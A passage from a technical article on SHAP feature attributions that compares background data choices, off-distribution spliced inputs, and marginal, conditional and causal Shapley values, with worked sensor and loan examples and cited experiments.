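When the two distributions differ, the attributions differ systematically. For a linear model, switching from old to new data changes the attribution to feature $i$ by $w_i(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[x_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[x_i])$ for every explained input. Suppose the bank's applicants earned 50,000 on average in the training data but now earn 60,000 on average. For an applicant earning 60,000, the attribution to income is −0.10 against the training data and zero against recent data. With the old background, her income counts in her favour, although it is typical of current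 applicants.

Old training rows are still the right background for some purposes, such as showing a regulator how a case compares with the population the bank used to validate its model. Describing the result as a comparison with current applicants would be a mistake.

Updating the background can hide faults in the data. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a mortality model on health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. In the last two surveys, they changed the unit of body weight from kilograms to pounds without adjusting the model. The attributions for weight were distorted in those surveys but kept the same general shape, so an analyst who didn't know where to look could have missed the problem. Explaining the model's error instead of its output revealed the problem among people who had died, but not among survivors.

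If the analyst had also replaced the background with rows from the faulty surveys, the problem would have been even harder to see. SHAP would have compared weights in pounds with other weights in pounds, and for a linear model the attributions to weight would again have averaged zero. The base value would still have changed, which is a good reason to monitor it and to keep an older background for comparison.

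Some systems have no training data. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, point out that many automated decision services run on hand-written rules, so their toolkit includes several ways to generate a background. If a service has already been running, a log of its real inputs seems a better source. With a controller, the log also depends on the controller's past actions, which makes the choice of background harder.

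### A different question, an error or noise?

Two analysts can explain the same output with different backgrounds and both be right. If one compares the applicant with all applicants and the other with accepted applicants, their attributions should differ. An error occurs when the background doesn't match the question the analyst claims to answer, and taking more rows from the wrong population doesn't fix it. For example, an analyst might report a comparison with the average applicant when the software used a row of zeros as the background.

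Even when the background population is right, using only a random sample of it adds noise to the attributions. Because the attributions are averages over background rows, this noise falls with the square root of the number of rows. In the sensor example, each row from operation gives the first sensor an attribution of either 6 or 0. With 100 random rows, the average has a standard error of 0.3 around the true value of 3, and reducing that error to 0.03 takes 10,000 rows.

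Hentschel measured this noise for the digit classifier by drawing 1,000 random backgrounds of 100 images each and keeping the network, the explained images and the sampled coalitions fixed. The attributions typically varied by about 10% of their usual size. Two explanations of the same image shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels.

SHAP explanations can be much less stable on tabular data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times on each prediction, with a new random background of 100 training rows each time. They used five types of model and four data sets (credit risk, loan delinquency, income and diabetes), and compared every pair of runs.

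The worst results came from a neural network that predicts delinquency from ten features, tested on 9,000 borrowers. The set of three most important features differed between the two runs in 49% of the comparisons, and the single most important feature differed in 43%. For about two thirds of the borrowers, the five runs didn't all put the same feature first. With the same type of network, that figure was only 8% on the credit-risk data and 11% on the diabetes data.

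Hwang and colleagues caution that their setup doesn't fully separate the effect of the background from that of coalition sampling. For the delinquency model, the background is the likely cause, because the budget of 1,024 covered every coalition of its ten features. The credit-risk data has sixteen features, so coalition sampling probably contributed there.

In the credit-risk data, the model gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Across the five runs, the amount of credit ranked from first to sixth in the explanation, and the number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh. No feature was among the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was unusual, since the typical case had three features that stayed near the top, but the model's high confidence did not indicate that the explanation was unstable. On the delinquency data, explanations of confident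 predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

The sizes of the attributions were much more stable than their order. Hwang and colleagues also measured the overall distance between two sets of attributions. With 100 or more background rows, it almost never exceeded the distance a simple random model would produce. Rankings can still change, because a small shift is enough to reorder features with similar attributions. A developer who reads the numbers may therefore see nothing wrong, even though a rejected customer who receives only the top reasons could be given different reasons after each run. This matters in the United States because credit rules there require lenders to give the key factors behind an adverse decision, as Albini and colleagues note.

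Larger backgrounds reduce the disagreement but require more computation. For the delinquency network, the share of comparisons with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows removed nearly all the disagreement. For the delinquency data, explaining the whole test set once with 100 rows already took about a day on a modern graphics processor. Using all 36,000 training rows would take 360 times as many model queries.

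Summarising the training data with k-means centres takes little computation and makes repeated runs agree closely, but the centres are a different background, and this agreement doesn't show that they represent the training data well. The software rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value in that column, and the resulting combination may match no real row. Hwang and colleagues compared several backgrounds with the full training set. Their cleanest comparison is for a decision tree, since some of their neural-network runs also differed in the model's output. For the tree, explanations based on k-means centres had a different top three from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for 100 random rows. Fixing the random seed causes a milder form of the same problem, because every run then agrees but the 100 rows are no more representative than before.

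## Why does SHAP query the model on inputs that never occur?

KernelSHAP splices values from the explained input with values from a background row without checking whether they can occur together. When features depend on each other, the resulting combinations are often impossible, even if every background row comes from recent operation.

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) illustrates this with two features whose values always lie on a ring. The explained input and every background row are on the ring, but many of the spliced inputs are not. Suppose the ring is a circle of radius 1, the explained input is (0.6, 0.8) and the background row is (0.8, 0.6). Keeping only the first feature of the explained input and taking the second from the background row gives (0.6, 0.6), which is inside the circle. Keeping only the second gives (0.8, 0.8),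 which is outside. Adding more background rows from the ring doesn't help, because a point whose first value is 0.6 lies on the circle only if its second value is 0.8 or −0.8.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, estimated how often this happens in two data sets, one of hourly bike rentals and one of incomes from the US census. They trained a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones and applied it to spliced inputs. With KernelSHAP's filling method, the classifier labelled 53.8% of the spliced inputs off-distribution for the bike data and 44.8% for the census data. These percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on the chosen cut-off. The classifier scored unseen real rows much like its training rows, which suggests that it wasn't simply reacting to new data.

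Other ways of filling in absent features did worse. Using one fixed baseline for every query raised the percentages to 66.6% and 75.6%, and drawing each absent feature separately raised them to 75.7% and 69.0%. Analysts in the study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) still rated explanations based on separate draws the clearest, so an explanation can evidently be easy to read even when the queries behind it were unrealistic.

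Lee and colleagues looked for spliced inputs that break a known rule of the data, such as an applicant aged 35 whose life stage is "older". On their real data sets, between 64% and 74% of coalitions, on average, broke at least one rule. That may be an overestimate, because their software infers some rules from patterns that have no exceptions in the data, and they acknowledge that such patterns can occur by chance in a small data set.

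### Models that agree on every real input

Impossible queries would matter little if the model's behaviour on real inputs determined its outputs everywhere else. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, explain why it doesn't. Suppose that $d$ hidden factors generate all $n$ features, with very little noise. Real inputs can then vary in only $d$ directions, and the features satisfy $n - d$ constraints:

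$$\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0, \qquad k = 1, \dots, n - d.$$

The inputs that satisfy all the constraints form the data manifold. For the two sensors, a single hidden factor, the true state of the system, determines both readings. The only constraint is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, and the manifold contains just the two operating states, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Since a constraint equals zero on every real input, adding a multiple of it to a model changes no output in operation. The two-sensor model is an example. For readings of 0 and 1, its code is equivalent to

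$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,x_1(x_1 - x_2).$$

Without the second term, this is the plain model $x_1$. The table compares the two models, using both operating states as the background and (1, 1) as the explained input. Bold marks inputs that never occur.

| | Plain model | Two-sensor model |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at **(1, 0)** | 1 | 11 |
| Output at **(0, 1)** | 0 | 0 |
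| Attribution to $x_1$ | 0.5 | 3 |
| Attribution to $x_2$ | 0 | −2.5 |

The two models give the same outputs in operation, but their marginal Shapley values are very different. Replacing the 10 in the formula with $c$ gives attributions of $0.5 + c/4$ and $-c/4$. Operating data put no limit on $c$, and therefore none on the attributions.

A programmer chose $c$ in this example, but nobody chooses what a trained model outputs on inputs that never occur. Training rewards a model for its outputs on real data, and its outputs elsewhere are a by-product of its architecture and of how the training happened to go. Frye and colleagues therefore call marginal Shapley values "perilously uncontrolled", especially for neural networks. When they tested a network that recognises handwritten digits, their spliced images mixed the pixels of several digits into shapes that nobody would write. The network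 made sensible predictions only when the coalition included most of the pixels, so the attributions came mainly from very large coalitions.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put a number on how far two such models' value functions can diverge. Suppose that two models $f$ and $f'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ within some region of inputs, and that no output of either is larger than $B$ in absolute value. If a share $q$ of the spliced inputs for coalition $S$ falls within the region, then

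$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le \varepsilon q + 2B(1 - q).$$

For the sensors, let the region be the two operating states, where the models agree exactly, so $\varepsilon = 0$. When only $x_1$ is present, half the spliced inputs are real and the largest output is 11, so the bound is 11. The actual difference is 5, because the value function is 6 for the two-sensor model and 1 for the plain one. The bound is loose because it covers the worst possible disagreement, but it shows that the difference is limited by how often the spliced inputs leave the region and how far apart the models can be outside it.

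If every spliced input were real, $q$ would be 1 and two models that agree on all real inputs would get identical attributions. Lin and colleagues call this property strong implementation invariance, and conditional Shapley values have it. Marginal values have only the weak version, which guarantees identical attributions only for models that agree on every input, real or not.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured the effect with two continuous features that had a correlation of 0.85. One model always output the first feature. Another did the same within a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data, but outside that region it added five times the second feature. Both models had a test error of zero. Marginal Shapley values ranked the first feature highest at all 500 points tested for the simple model, but ranked the second feature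 highest at more than half of the points for the altered one. The researchers chose the size of the alteration, so the experiment shows how bad the problem can get rather than how bad it usually is. They also warn that someone could make a biased model look harmless by deliberately exploiting the way these values depend on the model's output outside the data.

### What goes wrong in experiments?

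Frye and colleagues provided some of the earliest experimental evidence. In one test, they knew the cause of every unusual case. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden factor, which was either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. They trained isolation forests, a standard model for detecting outliers, and each forest classified its data perfectly.

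A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the five features that are inconsistent with the rest. By this standard, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

The errors arise because splicing creates new outliers. Suppose the hidden factor is 1 and a coalition keeps five of the features that read it correctly. If the background row comes from a case where the factor is 0, the spliced input has five readings near 1 and fifteen near 0, which is the pattern of an outlier. The forest flags it even though the coalition contains none of the faulty features, so SHAP gives some of the credit to features that were working properly.

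There are three reasons to be cautious about the error rates. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if even one of the five features missed the top five. They also judged explanations by how the data were generated, so if a forest relied heavily on some other feature, a "wrong" explanation could be faithful to the forest. Finally, the conditional values had an advantage they rarely have in practice, because Frye and colleagues knew the true distribution and could sample from it directly. The created outliers are still strong evidence of a problem, because when none of the faulty features was present, the forests' outputs on spliced inputs were very different from their outputs on ordinary rows.

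Another experiment used census data to compare two neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Frye and colleagues made the second network by fine-tuning the first to respond less to the column for sex. The networks were equally accurate and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Frye and colleagues summarised each network with global Shapley values, which average a feature's attributions to the predicted probability of the correct answer. The marginal global value for sex was zero for the second network but not for the first, while the conditional values were similar for both.

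The zero correctly indicates that the second network's output hardly changes when only the sex column changes. But other columns carry much of the same information, so the zero doesn't show that the network treats men and women alike, which is what an auditor would want to know. The comparison is also less clear-cut than the sensor example, because the networks disagreed on 1.5% of the data, and those cases could include people for whom the sex column had made the difference.

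Zeros can also mislead practitioners who use SHAP to decide which features to discard. They often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a data set and drop the features with a low average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function on a ring of inputs whose first feature has an attribution of zero at every real input, even though the output clearly varies with that feature. The example is deliberately extreme and doesn't show that such zeros are common, but it does show that they don't prove a feature is irrelevant to the output.

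They solve this by explaining additional unrealistic inputs. They define the extended support as all combinations of values that the features take individually, which for the sensors means all four pairs of readings. They prove that if a feature's attribution is zero at every input in this larger set, the function ignores the feature throughout the set. An analyst can sample from the set by shuffling each column of the data separately. Shuffling is the right choice for checking whether the code uses a column at all, even though the shuffled background gave a misleading base value for the sensors earlier.

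### When do spliced inputs do no harm?

Counting impossible queries doesn't show how much they distort an explanation. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a loan model that used an applicant's age and life stage, where age determines life stage. On real applicants, the output depended only on age. On impossible combinations, it also depended on life stage, with a strength they varied from 0 to 10. KernelSHAP queried impossible combinations in 31.8% of coalitions at every strength. At strength zero, the model ignored life stage, so these queries did no harm. As the strength increased, KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age for more and more applicants.

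#### Independent features

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) notes that if the features are independent, fixing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the others, so spliced inputs are as realistic as any others. But Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires full mutual independence, which a bank's records of debts, income and age are unlikely to have.

Even when every combination of readings can occur, KernelSHAP can give rare ones too much weight. Suppose the two sensors disagree 1% of the time, with each direction equally likely. The input (1, 0) is now part of the operating distribution, so an engineer can observe and test the model's output of 11. When the first sensor reads 1, the second reads 0 only 1% of the time, so the average output is 1.1. But KernelSHAP takes the second reading from the whole background, where half the readings are 0.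 This gives (1, 0) fifty times its proper weight in the average, so the value for keeping $x_1$ alone is still 6.

Zhao and colleagues separate the difference between a marginal value function and the conditional one into two parts. One part comes from the model's outputs on inputs that never occur, and the other comes from real inputs that receive the wrong weight. Removing the impossible inputs would correct only the first part.

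Wrong weighting can even reverse the sign of a feature's global value. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to classify abalone, a type of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age from eight physical measurements, mostly closely related weights and lengths. One measurement received a large negative marginal global value, which would suggest that it made the network less accurate, but the conditional values were positive for all eight measurements.

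They use a made-up medical example to explain how this can happen. Patients with severe disease usually receive more intensive treatment and die more often, but for a given severity, more treatment slightly lowers the risk of death. In the data as a whole, intensive treatment is therefore associated with a higher risk of death. Splicing puts too much weight on mildly ill patients who received intensive treatment, a real but uncommon group, and treatment intensity then appears to reduce the model's accuracy. The negative number is a correct average over the spliced inputs, but it is not the feature's share of the model's accuracy on real patients.

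#### Additive models

For an additive model, $f(x) = h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_n(x_n)$, KernelSHAP still runs the model on impossible combinations, but they have no effect on the attributions. As with linear models, a feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features, so

$$\phi_i = h_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} h_i(b_i^k).$$

Each feature's attribution depends only on how the model treats the values that feature takes in the explained input and the background. A hidden branch like the one in the two-sensor model can't affect the attribution, because such a branch requires an interaction between two features.

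But additivity doesn't make the attributions unique. Zhao and colleagues consider a price recorded in two currencies, with $x_1 = 2x_2$ in every real record. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$ on all real inputs. For a record of (2, 1), compared with averages of zero, the first model's attributions are 20 and 1, and the second's are 2 and 19. The difference between the models is $9(x_1 - 2x_2)$, again a multiple of the constraint. As with the sensors, each set of attributions correctly describes which column its model relies on most, which matters to a programmer but not to an operator.

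#### Models that extrapolate smoothly

Smoothness limits how much a model's output on an impossible input can differ from its output on the nearest real one. Lin and colleagues assume that a model's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. If two such models agree on all real inputs, their outputs on a spliced input at distance $r$ from the nearest real one can differ by at most $2Lr$, because each is within $Lr$ of the output they share at that real input.

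In the coalitions that the Shapley kernel weights most heavily, spliced inputs differ from a real row in only one feature. That feature can still change a lot. For the 22-year-old with thirty years of employment, it changes by several decades.

The guarantee is also weak when $L$ is large. The plain sensor model changes by at most 1 when one reading switches, while the two-sensor model jumps by 10 between (1, 1) and (1, 0). Most neural networks have a finite $L$, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful. Decision trees have no finite $L$ because their outputs jump at each threshold. If a tree splits on both age and years of employment, an impossible combination of the two may land in a branch whose output is unrelated to either of the real applicants who supplied the values.

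## Should absent features be drawn independently or conditionally?

Drawing the absent features given the present ones, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition, keeps impossible combinations out of the calculation. Researchers disagree about whether this improves or worsens SHAP, and the two-sensor system shows why. The table adds a third model, which outputs $x_2$. All three models output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), the only inputs that occur in operation. The attributions are for (1, 1), with the first sensor's listed first.

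| Model | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1$, plus 10 if only the first sensor reads 1 | 3 and −2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The conditional values are the same for every model because the calculation never uses an output at (1, 0) or (0, 1). This removes the puzzling 3 and −2.5, but it also gives half the credit for the plain model's output to a sensor that model doesn't use.

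### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values in four steps:

1. The thing to explain is an algorithm's output, not the fact about the world that the output estimates.
2. The algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the features affect each other in the world.
3. An input is distinct from the real feature it records. A bank clerk can type a different income into the form without changing what the applicant earns, and the other fields stay as they were.
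4. To find out what some inputs contribute, one should therefore set them by hand and leave the others alone, which means drawing the others from their usual joint distribution.

They express this in the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, where $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ to these values instead of merely observing them. If $Y$ is the model's output, the four steps give

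$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}}[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Observing a feature's value is different from setting it. Applicants who are 22 tend to have short employment records, so the average output over 22-year-olds reflects both their age and their employment, whereas typing 22 into the age field changes only the age.

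A feature can have a nonzero conditional SHAP value even if the model doesn't depend on it. For example, the model $x_1$ ignores the second sensor, but that sensor's conditional value is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is 0.25 at (1, 1) and −0.25 at (0, 0).

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models and found that marginal values came closer to the correct attributions than conditional values did. This result was almost guaranteed, because they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the formula for the marginal value of a linear model.

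Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds a further objection. Take a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The first feature's conditional value is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Bigl(x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}\Bigr) + \frac{\rho\beta_2 x_1}{2}.$$

If the model ignores the first feature, $\beta_1$ is zero, but the feature's conditional SHAP value is still $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. Rozenfeld traces this to the order in which features are added. Whichever feature is added first gets credit for what it predicts about the other, as if it had caused it. Conditional values average over both orders, and so over two opposite causal assumptions, although the data contain only a correlation. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional values are fundamentally flawed.

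That conclusion is right for anyone who reads the attributions as causal effects, but a conditional expectation can also be a statement about prediction. Someone who learns that the second sensor's value is 1 should raise their estimate of the plain model's output from 0.5 to 1, even though the model never uses that sensor. Read this way, the attribution of 0.25 measures how informative the sensor is about the output, and it involves no mistake about causes.

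### Which axioms do conditional values break?

Sundararajan and Najmi applied the Shapley axioms to the model instead of the value function and found that conditional values violate the dummy axiom, as in their example where the ignored feature $x$ received 11.25. The same happened with a linear model they trained to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still received nonzero conditional values.

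Their example of a failure of linearity uses the same data, in which nearly every row is (1, 1) or (1, 2) and the explained input is a rare (5, 5). They split the model $y^2 + x$ into $y^2$ and $x$. The feature $y$ receives 22.5 for $y^2$ alone and 0 for $x$ alone, so linearity seems to require 22.5 for the whole model, but the conditional value of $y$ is 13.25.

This failure of linearity depends on listing only the features that each part uses. If we list both features for both parts, $y$ receives 11.25 from the first part and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25, and linearity holds. The example is another consequence of the dummy failure, in which adding an unused feature to the list changes the attributions of the used ones. Sundararajan and Najmi also found large failures of linearity when they combined just two small decision trees, probably for the same reason, since each tree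 uses only a few features.

Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. For the model $100x + y$ with three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 increases the output from 100 to 101. But the conditional SHAP value of $y$ falls from about +16.1 to −7.9, because a $y$ of 0 occurs only in a row with a high output. A reader could easily conclude that raising $y$ lowers the model's output. The marginal SHAP value rises from about −0.67 to +0.33, as expected.

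Conditional values estimated by matching rows also give every feature the same attribution when no other row matches. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements was enough to cause this. This is a serious practical problem, but it comes from exact matching rather than from the definition of conditional values, and other ways of estimating the conditional distribution don't have it.

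Marginal values satisfy dummy and linearity because they average attributions computed against each background row, and those attributions satisfy both properties. Whether marginal values satisfy symmetry is less clear. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. If the first feature is 2 in 90% of rows and the second in only 10%, their attributions at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unusual value does contribute more to the output's distance from the average, which seems right. The example doesn't favour marginal or conditional values, since the two coincide when features are independent.

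### The case for conditional values

The opposing argument, for drawing absent features conditionally, is that models that behave identically in operation should get identical explanations. Models are trained and tested only on inputs that occur, and their users will rarely see any others. If two models give the same output on every such input, replacing one with the other changes no decision, so an explanation that changed would have to describe something other than those decisions. Conditional values guarantee that the two models get the same explanation.

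Frye and colleagues, the main proponents of this view, give evidence that such outputs distort attributions in practice. The view's weak point is its assumption that only normal operation matters. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails and reads 0 can't tell from the conditional values of 0.25 and 0.25 that the output would be 11.

Conditional values also depend on which columns are in the data. Suppose the control system has ten sensors that always agree, and the model outputs the reading of the first. Any one reading is enough to predict the output, so each sensor receives 0.05. The first sensor would receive 0.5 if the other nine, which the model ignores, were not in the data.

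In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, it received substantial conditional SHAP values, and the other features' attributions shrank.

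They think this could help detect bias. If a bank removes a sensitive feature from its model but other columns still carry the same information, conditional values could reveal this. Sundararajan and Najmi see the same property as a problem, because an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature it never reads. Both accounts are correct. A nonzero conditional value for sex indicates that sex helps predict the model's outputs among real applicants, but it doesn't show whether the model reads the column or whether the association is unfair.

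### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues argue that neither choice is right in general. Marginal values, which they call interventional, are "true to the model" because they give credit only to features that the model uses. Conditional values, which they call observational, are "true to the data" because they share credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues tested each kind of value on a task where they expected it to do better.

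The first task used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features, one at a time, with their population means. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

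This result follows almost directly from the design. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in log odds from replacing that feature with its mean while the others stay fixed. The experiment confirms that marginal values measure the effect of such a replacement. It doesn't show that applicants could change one feature alone, since a higher income would probably alter other entries in the record too.

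For the second task, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity (RNA sequencing) from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes were causal. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values.

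The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at every point in the list, though both rankings did better than chance. A Lasso regression often keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest, including genes that matter. The dropped genes have marginal values of zero because the model doesn't use them, but conditional values assign them some credit, which is an advantage for a biologist choosing which genes to test next.

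Chen and colleagues also tried an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to spread its coefficients across correlated features. Marginal values for this model recovered more causal genes than marginal values for the Lasso, and about as many as the conditional approach. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. When the aim is to learn about the world, choosing a more suitable model may work as well as choosing a different value function. The simulated response was a simple sum, so the experiment provides little evidence about processes with interactions.

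### Causal Shapley values

Correlation alone doesn't show what would happen if a feature in the world changed. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a value function that uses causal knowledge to answer this. Like Janzing and colleagues, they define it by intervention:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,].$$

Janzing and colleagues treat the intervention as a change to only an entry in the model's input, while Heskes and colleagues treat it as a change to the real feature, which also changes any features that causally depend on it.

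They illustrate this with a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. The season affects the temperature, so it indirectly affects the prediction even though the model doesn't use it. Marginal values include only direct effects, so they give the season no credit, while causal values give it some. If the causal arrow ran the other way, or if a common cause produced the correlation, changing the unused feature would not affect the one the model uses, and its causal value would be zero. Conditional values would be the same in all of these cases, because they depend only on the correlation.

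The sensor example shows how much the attributions can depend on the assumed causal structure. Every row of the next table uses the same operating data, and the attributions are again for (1, 1).

| Why the sensors agree | Model $x_1$ | Two-sensor model |
|---|---|---|
| The system's true state sets both readings | 0.5 and 0 | 3 and −2.5 |
| The first reading sets the second | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
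| The second reading sets the first | 0.25 and 0.25 | 2.75 and −2.25 |

The top row describes the system introduced earlier, in which changing one reading has no effect on the other. The causal values therefore equal the marginal ones. The calculation still queries the model at (1, 0), so causal Shapley values do not always avoid impossible inputs. In the middle row, setting the first reading to 1 also sets the second to 1, so the branch that adds 10 never runs.

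Heskes and colleagues tested their method on a tree-based model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with seven features covering the long-term trend, the season and the weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, two days with temperatures of about 13°C and similar predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. With marginal values, almost all the credit for both predictions went to temperature. With causal values, some credit also went to the season, and the values differed between the days because 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

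They prefer this explanation because it fits psychological theories of how people assign causes, but they didn't test it on people. It also requires an analyst to supply a rough causal ordering of the features, though not a complete causal diagram. For features at the same level, the analyst must judge whether they influence each other or share a common cause. If that judgement is wrong, the data may not reveal it, as the table shows.

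A related variant counts only the orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects, so the season gets all the credit for its indirect effect. Heskes and colleagues point out that this makes the attributions sensitive to causal links with no effect. In their example, a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and each feature receives 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding a causal link with zero effect from the first feature to the second changes their attributions to 0 and 1/2, respectively.

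### Which requirements conflict?

Taufiq and colleagues object to marginal values because they depend on outputs that may be irrelevant in practice, and to conditional values because they depend too heavily on correlations. In their test with two correlated features and a model that used only the first, conditional values ranked the unused feature higher at more than 30% of the points.

Taufiq and colleagues also tested marginal and conditional values on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and on crime data from US communities. They built classifiers that used only race (in the community data, the white share of the population) on realistic inputs but switched to two irrelevant added columns on unrealistic ones. An explanation of the classifiers' real decisions should therefore rank race first. On both data sets, marginal values ranked one of the added columns first more often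 than race, because the spliced inputs were unrealistic and triggered the switch. Conditional values did the same, because the added columns were correlated with race. The researchers created that correlation to expose this weakness, so the experiment doesn't show how often conditional values fail this way in practice.

It would be natural to hope for a method that avoids both problems completely. When some combinations of features never occur, no such method exists. Consider three requirements:

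- The attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output.
- A feature that the model never reads receives zero.
- Two models that agree on every input in operation receive the same attributions.

The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ are enough to show the conflict. By the second requirement, the second sensor must get zero attribution for the model $x_1$, and the first sensor must get zero for the model $x_2$. The two models give the same output in operation, so by the third requirement both sensors must get zero for both models. But by the first requirement, the attributions at (1, 1) must add up to 0.5. This argument doesn't use the Shapley formula, so it applies to any attribution method.

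Marginal values do not meet the third requirement, and conditional values do not meet the second. Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that uses marginal draws but discards spliced inputs outside a chosen region. If that region contains only the two operating states, the method also gives 0.25 and 0.25 for every model in the first table. With a larger region, the results move closer to the marginal values and depend more on what the model does outside normal operation.

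The conflict disappears if every combination of values can occur, even rarely. If the sensors disagree 1% of the time, with each direction equally likely, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ no longer give the same output on every input that occurs. Marginal values then satisfy all three requirements, though they still give the rare combinations far too much weight. Conditional values still fail the second requirement because they give the unread sensor 0.245 for the model $x_1$ at (1, 1).

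### Which question does each choice answer?

| Absent features | Question answered | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How does the output depend on the values passed to the model, including combinations that never occur? | Background rows |
| Conditional | How does learning each feature's value change the output one would expect in operation? | An estimate of how the features depend on each other |
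| Causal | How would the output change if someone changed the feature in the world? | That estimate and some causal knowledge |

In the bank example, a programmer who wants to check whether the code uses the age column should choose marginal values. An auditor who wants to know whether the model's outputs vary with age among real applicants could use conditional values, or simply compare the average outputs for different age groups. The best choice for the rejected applicant depends on what she wants to know. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for her, which is reasonable if she wants to know which entries in her record counted against her. If she wants to know what would happen after she found a better-paid job, causal values come closer to answering her question, because the new job would also change her length of employment and perhaps her debts.

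### How did analysts respond?

People usually can't tell from a SHAP chart which of these questions it answers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes a study in which 37 people, only five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across credit, income, maternal health and fraud data. They reviewed cases with explanations from eight value functions or with no explanation. The explanations all had the same layout, with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons generated from them.

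After each case, participants rated the explanation as clear or confusing and their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They weren't asked which kind of explanation they preferred. The table's odds ratios compare clarity with the average across all explanations, and compare confidence and accuracy with having no explanation. A value above 1 means a higher rating or more correct decisions.

| Absent features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
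|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, all from one row | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, each drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

Participants found explanations based on separate draws the clearest. They rated marginal values from whole rows and conditional values similarly clear, so the study gives little reason to prefer either for clarity.

Conditional values clearly increased people's confidence in their decisions, as did two other methods, one using column means and the other using counterfactual inputs. None of the eight methods reliably improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The study left out causal values because they require strong causal assumptions and take too long to compute for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

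## How can attributions be computed without leaving the data distribution?

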